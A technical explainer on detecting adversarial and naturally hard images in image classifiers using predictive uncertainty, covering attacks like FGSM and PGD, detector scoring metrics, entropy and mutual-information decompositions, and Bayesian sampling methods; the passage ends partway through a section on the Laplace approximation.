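# Detecting adversarial examples from predictive uncertainty, and what the ImageNet-A benchmark tests

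## Adversarial inputs, naturally hard images and how a detector is scored

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dragonfly" or "candle". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of weights that are adjusted during training to fit labelled examples. Such a network can be very accurate on pictures that resemble its training data and still misclassify others, often with no outward sign of error. Researchers have tried to detect these errors by measuring the classifier's uncertainty, often by comparing the predictions of several models, and flagging pictures for which the uncertainty is high.

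Researchers have tested uncertainty-based detectors on images that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier and on unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The best-known collection of such photographs is ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500. Both kinds of image are called "adversarial", so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

### Class probabilities

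The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is the simplest available measure of confidence.

Taken literally, the softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. It could in principle have spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, but the exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, and there is no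 eleventh option for "not a digit". Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, meaning that the model treats its training classes as the only ones that exist.

### Attacks as optimisation

Training lowers a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image, in the direction that makes the loss go up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a maximisation over a set of allowed changes $\delta$. With the limit that most of this literature uses, it reads

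$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255. The attack succeeds if the predicted class of $x + \delta$ is wrong, and the result is an adversarial example. A high loss is only a means to that end, though generally an effective one.

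The cheapest way to attempt the maximisation is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, and each value then moves by the maximum allowed amount, $\epsilon$.

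Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$ even though the limit on each value stays the same, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, the method changed the class that the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned to a photograph.

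The same work also tested altered MNIST digits, with a much larger limit on how far each pixel could change, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network misclassified 89.4% of these digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack was not designed to produce confident errors, but it did, so a detector that flags only low-confidence predictions would have missed many of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$:

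$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ brings any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each new position, it can follow a curved loss surface that FGSM treats as flat. It can also restart from many random points inside the permitted box. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it, and they allow that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

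Robust accuracy, the usual measure of a network's resistance, is the share of test images for which no successful change exists within the limit. Nobody can check every allowed change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images on which they all fail, which gives an upper bound. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. Defences have made networks more robust since 2014, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli judge that they are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

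### Photographs that nobody altered

An attacker might try more than small changes to a correctly classified picture. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They define it broadly as an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake, so what counts is who supplied the input. In one of their cases, a pirate streams a boxing match past an automated copyright filter. He can crop the picture as visibly as he likes because his viewers will put up with it.

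Research on detection mostly uses "adversarial example" in the narrower sense of an input that an attacker has altered, usually within a small fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. This definition makes clear which images a detector is supposed to catch.

The phrase "natural adversarial example" applies the word "adversarial" to unaltered photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected such photographs and kept those that ResNet-50 misclassified. They quote the same attacker-based definition and argue that the word still fits because someone can choose real images adversarially as well as manufacture them. This argument has some merit. The taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues includes an attacker who may submit any picture that looks unsuspicious, and that attacker could submit one of these photographs. But researchers selected the photographs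 with a filter, and no attacker was involved.

The two kinds of input differ in a way that matters to a detector. Removing the perturbation $\delta$ from an adversarial example in the narrow sense usually restores the correct label. A naturally hard photograph has no such clean version, because whatever makes it hard, such as a cluttered background or an odd angle, is part of the scene.

The other difference is that a collection of photographs stays the same whatever detector one builds, whereas an attack is a procedure whose output can depend on the model it targets. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to act before the defender, the altered images form a stable population that the defender can learn to recognise statistically. If the attack takes the defender's own weights as an input, there is no stable population to learn. An attacker who knows about the detector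 can also target the uncertainty score.

### Four tasks that share one mechanism

A detector flags an input $x$ when a score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The score can be any number computed from the image, such as one minus the largest class probability. The choice of test images, rather than this mechanism, determines what a flag is supposed to mean.

Inputs that resemble the training data are usually called in-distribution, and those that don't are called out-of-distribution. An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different. Under semantic shift, the image shows something outside the list of classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that may need one detector for unknown concepts, such as the first bicycle it encounters,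 and another for night-time, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) use a classifier that separates apes from bears, which is a useful example for comparing the tasks.

| Task | What the detector should flag | What it should let pass | Ape-or-bear example to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
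| Attack detection | Inputs that an attacker has altered | Unaltered inputs | A familiar ape plus a small computed change |
| Shift detection | Known classes under changed conditions | Images like the training data | An ape of a breed absent from training |
| New-class detection | Images of classes outside the list | Images of listed classes | A meerkat |
| Error detection | Inputs that the classifier gets wrong | Inputs that it gets right | Any bear that gets the label "ape" |

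If a classifier correctly labels an ape of an unfamiliar breed, a shift detector should flag the image but an error detector should not. If it labels an ordinary bear "ape", only the error detector should flag the image. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish an "outlier label", which depends only on where an image came from, from a "failure label", which depends on the classifier's prediction. They complain that the stated purpose of most work on out-of-distribution detection is to detect failures, but the tests use outlier labels. Such a test rewards a detector for not flagging ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

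The mismatch shows up when detectors are used to catch errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that detectors built to spot out-of-distribution inputs from a network's internal features consistently do worse at this task than the largest predicted probability.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's uncertainty reflects doubt about which known label to assign, not whether the image comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier can confidently label an airplane "cat" if the image shares the features that separate cats from dogs, and it can be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous image. They regard this as a flaw in the whole approach that better scores will not fix. The objection seems right when uncertainty is used to test where an image came from. It is weaker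 when uncertainty is used to detect errors, because doubt about the label is much more closely related to whether the label is wrong.

Attack detection does not fit neatly with the other detection tasks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, lists adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift, alongside changes of style. This describes the images fairly, since their true class stays the same, but it leaves out the attacker, who can respond to the detector, unlike a natural cause of shift such as nightfall.

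Papers use different names for the task of detecting ImageNet-A images. These photographs belong to known classes but differ from the usual test images, and the classifiers of the time got most of them wrong. They are therefore reasonable targets for shift detection or error detection, and Shin and Kim use them for error detection. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023), which introduced a search-based way of estimating uncertainty called QUAM, scores the same photographs under the heading "adversarial example detection", although nobody had altered them.

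### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is a target, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers instead vary the threshold and measure the detection rate, which is the share of targets flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs flagged. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

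The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three targets score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three ordinary inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The targets at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three ordinary inputs, and the target at 0.3 scores higher than two of them. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

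AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly inflated confidence can still make a useful detector. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on the test images it misclassified. Its confidence was generally even higher on the images it classified correctly, and the AUROC for telling errors from successes was 0.93.

The false positive rate at 95% detection uses a single threshold instead of averaging over all of them. It is the fraction of ordinary inputs flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the targets. In the toy example, catching 95% of three targets means catching all three, so the threshold has to drop to 0.3, which also flags the ordinary input at 0.5. The detector therefore has a false positive rate of one in three, even though its AUROC is 0.89.

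Papers differ in which class they call "positive", and this can change what a false positive rate measures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution images as the positives, so a false positive rate of 10% means that the detector misses 10% of out-of-distribution images. In a paper that treats out-of-distribution images as the positives, the same rate would mean that the detector wrongly flags 10% of in-distribution images.

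Neither measure reflects how rare the targets are, but precision, the share of flagged inputs that are targets, does. The AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. In the toy example it is about 0.92, compared with a chance level of 0.5. If each ordinary input is replaced by a hundred others with the same score, the AUROC stays the same. But catching all three targets now requires flagging 103 inputs, and the AUPR drops to about 0.68, compared with a chance level of 0.01.

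The same gap appears in real data. On that CIFAR-10 network, the detector had an AUROC of 0.93 but an AUPR of 0.43 with the errors, about 5% of the test images, as the positive class. Chance AUPR was 0.05, so the detector was informative, but it was much further from usable than its AUROC suggests.

In error detection, the targets are the images the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that changes the classifier therefore also changes the test it is scored on. It could raise its AUROC while making the classifier less accurate, if the added errors are easy to detect.

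### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most of these scores measure uncertainty, which the literature divides into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous inputs or noisy labels, and it remains even if the model is known. Valdenegro-Toro compares it to measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading is equally noisy no matter how many times the measurement is repeated. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and it shows up as disagreement among models that all fit the training data. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats, a problem that more pictures of cats would fix.

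Hopes of detecting attacks rest mainly on epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's weights. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* argues that an adversarial example shows the model is wrong for that input, so this uncertainty should be higher there. That may not always hold, because Goodfellow and colleagues observed early on that models with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. If the models also predict the same wrong class, a score based on their disagreement will miss the example.

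## Turning several predictions into an uncertainty score

A score built on disagreement has to reduce several lists of class probabilities to one number. Suppose that $M$ models, all of which fit the training data, each produce such a list for the same photograph, and that model $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(m)}$. The models may be separately trained networks or random variants of one network, and the formulas are the same either way. They start from the average prediction:

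$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_k^{(m)}$$

In Bayesian terms, the models are draws from the posterior, the probability distribution over a model's weights given the training data. The average $\bar p$ then approximates the average prediction of all possible models, weighted by posterior probability.

### Entropy and its two parts

The entropy of a list of probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

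Predictive entropy, $H(\bar p)$, is the entropy of the average prediction and measures total uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

Predictive entropy can be high because every model is unsure, or because each model is sure of a different class. To separate the two, one computes the entropy of each model's own prediction, averages these entropies, and subtracts the result from the predictive entropy. The remainder is the mutual information $I$:

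$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + I$$

The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information for epistemic uncertainty. Writing out the subtraction, and replacing the $\bar p_k$ in front of the logarithm with its definition, gives

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

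KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the individual models' predictions from their mean, and it is zero exactly when all the models give the same probabilities.

The name refers to the information that the label and the weights carry about each other. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe it as the amount one would expect to learn about the weights by finding out the image's true label. If all plausible models make the same prediction, finding out the label gives no reason to favour one model over another, and so no information about the weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026),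 a survey of the field, still treats this split as standard.

Three cases with two models and two classes show how the quantities behave. The figures use natural logarithms and are rounded to two places.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
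| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Two models can give the same average prediction, and therefore the same predictive entropy, whether both are uncertain or each confidently predicts a different class. Mutual information differs between these two cases.

The difference between predictive entropy and mutual information matters for false alarms. A sloppily written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy even though nobody has tampered with it. Smith and Gal tested this on MNIST. They took 3,000 pairs of digits from different classes and made a halfway image from each pair in two ways. One was to blend the pixels, which superimposes the two digits and gives an image unlike anything in the training set. The other was to blend the digits' compressed codes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. This tends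 to give a believable digit of ambiguous class. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information was clearly higher for the pixel blends. If adversarial examples also lie away from natural images, as Smith and Gal hypothesise, mutual information should be the better detector.

### When every model is confidently wrong

An average of entropies can't be negative, so the decomposition implies a limit:

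$$0 \le I \le H(\bar p)$$

Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. If the correct class in the last row of the table is the second one, both models are wrong with 99% confidence, yet the predictive entropy is 0.06 and the mutual information is zero. No score computed from the probabilities alone can separate this image from one that both models get right with 99% confidence, because both images produce the same kind of probabilities.

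Attacks tend to push images towards this case. Smith and Gal point out that an attack lowers the probability of the current class or raises that of a target class. Because the probabilities sum to one, an attack that succeeds by a wide margin leaves most of the probability on a single wrong class, which lowers the entropy as a side effect.

However, the limit depends on the entropy of the average prediction, which an attack on one model doesn't necessarily lower. If the attack fools one network and the others keep their original prediction, the average spreads over two classes, and both predictive entropy and mutual information rise. In Smith and Gal's detection test on pictures of cats and dogs, though, predictive entropy did much worse than chance at detecting repeated-step attacks, while mutual information did moderately better than chance.

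### Variance as a stand-in

Several early detectors used a simpler score, the softmax variance. For each class, one takes the variance of its probability across the models, and then averages over the classes. Smith and Gal explain why this rather ad hoc score works. Mutual information can be written as

$$I = \sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)} \ln p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k\Big]$$

Near $p = 1$, the logarithm $\ln p$ is approximately $p - 1$. Substituting this in both places produces squared terms and linear terms. The linear terms cancel, because the average of $p_k^{(m)}$ over the models is $\bar p_k$, and what remains is

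$$I \approx \sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(p_k^{(m)}\big)^2 - \bar p_k^{\,2}\Big]$$

The bracket is the variance of class $k$'s probability across the models. The leading term of mutual information is therefore the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes. Because the number of classes is constant, this term ranks images in the same order as the softmax variance.

The approximation is rough. For the two models that contradict each other, it gives 0.48 instead of 0.64, and it gets worse for small probabilities. At $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is −4.6, while $p - 1$ is −0.99. As a result, variance and mutual information can rank images differently. For example, if two models assign the first class probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 on one image, and 0.89 and 0.99 on another, the variance is the same for both images, but the mutual information is 0.005 for the first and 0.026 for the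 second. Mutual information is higher for the second image because the models' probabilities for the other class, 11% and 1%, differ by a factor of eleven. Variance is mostly insensitive to such ratios.

How much the choice of score matters seems to depend on the setting. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probability. The two scores ranked test samples in almost the same order, with a Kendall rank correlation between 0.85 and 0.98 (1 means identical orderings).

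*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a family of uncertainty measures from loss functions. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning which model is right instead of predicting with the average. With the logarithmic loss, this reduction is mutual information. With the Brier loss, which is the squared error of the probabilities, it is exactly the variance summed over classes, so Smith and Gal's leading term is a legitimate measure in its own right as well as an approximation.

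Hofman and colleagues tested how well the measures separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In one test, they used a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, random variants of that network as the models, and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.835, and summed variance had 0.830. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the same test gave 0.969 and 0.580. This is probably because most of the average probabilities are tiny when there are a thousand classes, and disagreement about them adds to mutual information but barely to variance. The number of classes can't be the only cause, though, because the gap was smaller (0.994 against 0.956) when the ImageNet models came from a different sampling method.

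The softmax may also discard useful evidence. *LiBRe* (2021), a Bayesian method for detecting attacks, measured the variance of a network's internal features instead of its output probabilities, and this detected adversarial examples much better than softmax variance did. *LiBRe* attributes this to the last steps of a classifier, which remove information irrelevant to choosing a class. Entropy and mutual information are computed from the same output probabilities, so they presumably lose that information too.

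### Doubts about the split

Mutual information has also drawn criticism as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises several results against it, including a 2023 proof by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. With two classes, for example, one natural way to represent complete ignorance is to spread the plausible models' probabilities for the first class evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a mutual information of about 0.19. Two models that confidently contradict each other reach 0.64, even though they leave only two possible values for that probability.

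Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this definition is inconsistent with using mutual information to measure it.

A detector only needs a score that ranks suspicious images above ordinary ones, so it can work despite many of these problems. Practical failures are more worrying. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which the aleatoric and epistemic terms were strongly correlated, and others in which mutual information fell as models grew larger, even when training data were limited or the images came from a different distribution.

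### Checking one chosen model

Mutual information treats all the models alike. In practice, someone has often already chosen a single trained network, perhaps by downloading it, and wants to know whether to trust its prediction on a particular image. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* proposes a different measure for this situation. Call the chosen network the reference model and its prediction $p^{\text{ref}}$. Its total uncertainty is

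$$H\big(p^{\text{ref}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p^{(m)}\big)$$

The aleatoric part is the reference model's entropy. The epistemic part is the expected divergence from the reference model to the other models that might be the true one.

The paper illustrates the difference with an epidemic. Early data are compatible with a range of infection rates, and each rate gives a different forecast of the number of people infected on a later date. Mutual information is the right measure for someone who has not yet chosen a rate and wants to know whether the choice matters for that date. Once someone has chosen a rate, the reference-model measure shows whether the other compatible rates give similar forecasts.

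The two measures differ sharply when the reference model is in the minority. Suppose that nine of ten models predict (0.99, 0.01) and the tenth predicts (0.01, 0.99). The mutual information is 0.29, whichever model is the reference. The divergence between the two opposing predictions is 4.50, so the average divergence from all ten models is 0.45 if the reference model is one of the nine and 4.05 if it is the tenth. A user of the tenth model has much more reason to worry, and only the average divergence reflects this.

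*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) contains an identity that makes the relation precise, for the case where the divergence runs in the opposite direction, from the plausible models to the reference:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, p^{\text{ref}}\big) = I + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p \,\|\, p^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The extra term is the gap between the average prediction and the reference model's. In the ten-model example, this gap is 0.16 when the reference model is in the majority and 3.77 when it is the dissenter. The direction makes no difference here because the models' predictions mirror each other.

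In general, the direction of the divergence matters. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, prefer to start from the model that makes the prediction, because the true model is unknown and so can't be used to predict. This choice makes the divergence sensitive to extreme candidates. If a contradicting model gave the reference model's class a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the divergence would rise from 4.5 to 9.1, although the two candidates contradict the reference about equally clearly. If the probability were zero, the divergence would be infinite.

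Unlike mutual information, the epistemic term here can exceed the entropy of the average prediction. It can also be large when the reference model is almost certain, which is useful if an attack has made that model confident without affecting the others. But if every candidate makes the same mistake, this term is also zero.

### Choosing a measure for the task

Schweighofer and colleagues place both formulations in a three-by-three grid. One axis is the model that makes the prediction, which can be a single network, the average of all the networks, or a network drawn at random each time. The other axis is the substitute for the unknown true model, which can be another single network, the average, or every plausible model in turn. Mutual information is the epistemic term for a random draw compared with the average, and the reference-model measure compares a single network with every plausible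 model.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested the grid with groups of ten separately trained networks on four image datasets. One test was selective prediction, in which the classifier declines to answer on the images with the highest uncertainty and the experimenter measures accuracy on the rest. When a single network made the predictions, average accuracy was 88.24% with the total reference-model measure, 88.12% with mutual information, and 79.67% with declining at random. When the average of the networks made the predictions, a measure suited to the average did best, at 90.30% against 89.46% for the reference-model measure. They conclude that the measure should match the model in use. The evidence is stronger for the average than for the single network, where the gain of 0.12 points over mutual information is about as large as the variation between runs. This pattern disappeared when they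 replaced the separately trained networks with random variants of one network, because measures centred on the original network then worked best whichever model made the predictions.

For the same task, Hofman and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use total uncertainty. It is best to decline the images with the highest expected loss first. If the average makes the prediction and the plausible models describe the possible truths, the expected loss is the total uncertainty for that loss function. When the loss counts errors, this is one minus the largest average probability, which is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline applied to several models at once. Hofman and colleagues tested the result with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicted the type of forest on plots of land. The average error over all rates of declining was 0.204 with this score, 0.234 with predictive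 entropy and 0.276 with mutual information. The argument assumes that the models represent the real uncertainty faithfully, and the score's advantage shrinks when they don't. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that with only two classes, all total measures rank the images in the same order, so the choice among them makes no difference.

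Hofman and colleagues report that mutual information works best for out-of-distribution detection, though they compared it only with other epistemic measures in this test. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Schweighofer and colleagues, who found that total and aleatoric measures beat every epistemic one in 15 of 16 pairings of datasets. When Schweighofer and colleagues made milder changes to CIFAR-10 images, such as adding noise or blur, epistemic measures were the most effective at intermediate severity. These results support Hofman and colleagues' warning that an AUROC in such tests reflects the kind of shift as well as the quality of the measure.

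The ranking of the measures also changed with the attack. Schweighofer and colleagues attacked one network with FGSM and PGD, both limited to 8/255, and kept only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. FGSM raised the network's own entropy, and total and aleatoric measures that drew on all the networks detected these images best. PGD lowered the attacked network's entropy below its level on the original images. The entropy of the average rose slightly, as expected if the other networks only partly shared the error, and epistemic measures detected these images best. The results probably differ because FGSM's single step often leaves an image near the boundary between two classes, while PGD's repeated steps move it well into the wrong class.

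The PGD result suggested that attacked images have lower uncertainty than ordinary ones, so Schweighofer and colleagues reversed the usual rule and flagged images with unusually low scores. The attacked network's own entropy, which had been worse than chance under the usual rule, then became the best detector. They don't offer this as a defence, since it relies on knowing in advance that the attack makes the network overconfident. The reversed rule would be backwards for FGSM, and an attacker who knew about it could constrain the attack to keep the entropy close to that of the original image.

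## Where the several models come from: ensembles, sampling and directed search

Mutual information and the reference-model measure both depend on which models one compares. Both miss a disagreement if the collection leaves out models that fit the training data equally well but contradict the others. The methods for producing the models differ in how much computation they need and which disagreements they miss.

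### The posterior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a set of weights $w$ after training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(w)$ describes which weights are plausible before training. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021), for example, uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network gives to all the training labels together. With this prior, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

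$$U(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The sum is the usual training loss over $N$ training images, and the squared term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Ordinary training therefore looks for the single set of weights with the highest posterior probability. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

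Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network of useful size. The denominator $p(D)$ is an integral over all possible weights. Trying only two values for each of 100 weights would take about $10^{30}$ evaluations, and image classifiers have millions of weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes, so finding one does not reveal the rest. However, the numerator is easy to compute for any set of weights, and some sampling methods need nothing else, as *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains.

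### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a sequence of weight settings, each of which depends only on the one before. A simple version proposes a small random change from $w$ to $w'$ and accepts it with probability $p(w' \mid D)/p(w \mid D)$, or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. The unknown $p(D)$ cancels in the ratio. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But the chain explores slowly if the changes are small, and large changes nearly always land on much less probable weights, so the chain rejects them.

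Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes large moves that the chain usually accepts. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $U(w)$. Each round gives the particle a random velocity $v$, follows its motion for a number of steps, and accepts the end point with probability

$$\min\big(1,\; e^{\,E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}}\big), \qquad E = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$$

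Frictionless motion conserves the total energy $E$, so only numerical errors from the finite step size can cause a rejection. The particle can travel a long way and still arrive at plausible weights.

HMC requires a lot of computation because every step needs a gradient over the whole training set. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, which introduced QUAM, it took about 14 hours on 36 processor cores for a three-layer network and a toy dataset of points in a plane. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes how to run HMC on modern networks by spreading the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. At test time, each input needs one prediction per stored sample.

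HMC is the usual standard for judging approximations that need less computation, because its samples converge to the true posterior as the number of steps goes to infinity. In practice, a single chain can stay near one mode for a very long time, which is a good reason to run several. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that such approximations often differ substantially from the HMC reference.

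### Adding noise to training

Stochastic-gradient MCMC replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a small batch of training images, as ordinary training does. The simplest version, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), dates from 2011. Its update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla \tilde U(w_t) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal noise, and $\nabla \tilde U$ is the estimated gradient of $U$. For a batch of $n$ images, the estimate multiplies the batch's contribution by $N/n$, so that it stands for the whole training set. Without the last term, this would be ordinary gradient descent with weight decay.

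A single weight with $U(w) = w^2/2$ shows why the noise has this particular size. The correct posterior is then a normal distribution with variance 1. With an exact gradient, the update becomes $w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta/2)\,w_t + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t$, and the variance settles at

$$\frac{1}{1 - \eta/4}$$

This is 1.0025 for a step size of 0.01 and 1.14 for a step size of 0.5. Small steps therefore give nearly the right spread, whereas gradient descent without noise would end at zero with no spread. Small steps also make the error from using batches less important, because that error enters the update in proportion to $\eta$, while the added noise is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is much larger when $\eta$ is small. SGLD can then omit HMC's acceptance test, though this introduces a small bias.

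SGLD needs roughly one long training run, with the weights saved at intervals. But small steps keep each sample close to the last, so the samples tend to come from the same mode and make similar predictions.

Stochastic-gradient HMC adds a velocity with friction, and its cyclical variant, cSG-HMC, also varies the step size to reach more modes. With friction $\alpha$, the updates are

$$v \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v - \eta\,\nabla \tilde U(w) + \sqrt{2\alpha\eta}\;\xi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

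The step size starts each cycle high, falls smoothly towards zero, and then jumps back up. Large steps at the start carry the weights away from the current mode, and the method collects samples later in the cycle, when the steps are small enough for the samples to be accurate. Whether a restart finds a mode with different predictions is still a matter of chance, because the update does not use the image being checked.

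### Working outwards from one trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Near the trained weights $\hat w$, it replaces $U$ with a quadratic bowl, which turns the posterior into a normal distribution:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\; H^{-1}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at $\hat w$. The samples spread farther from $\hat w$ in directions where the loss rises more slowly.

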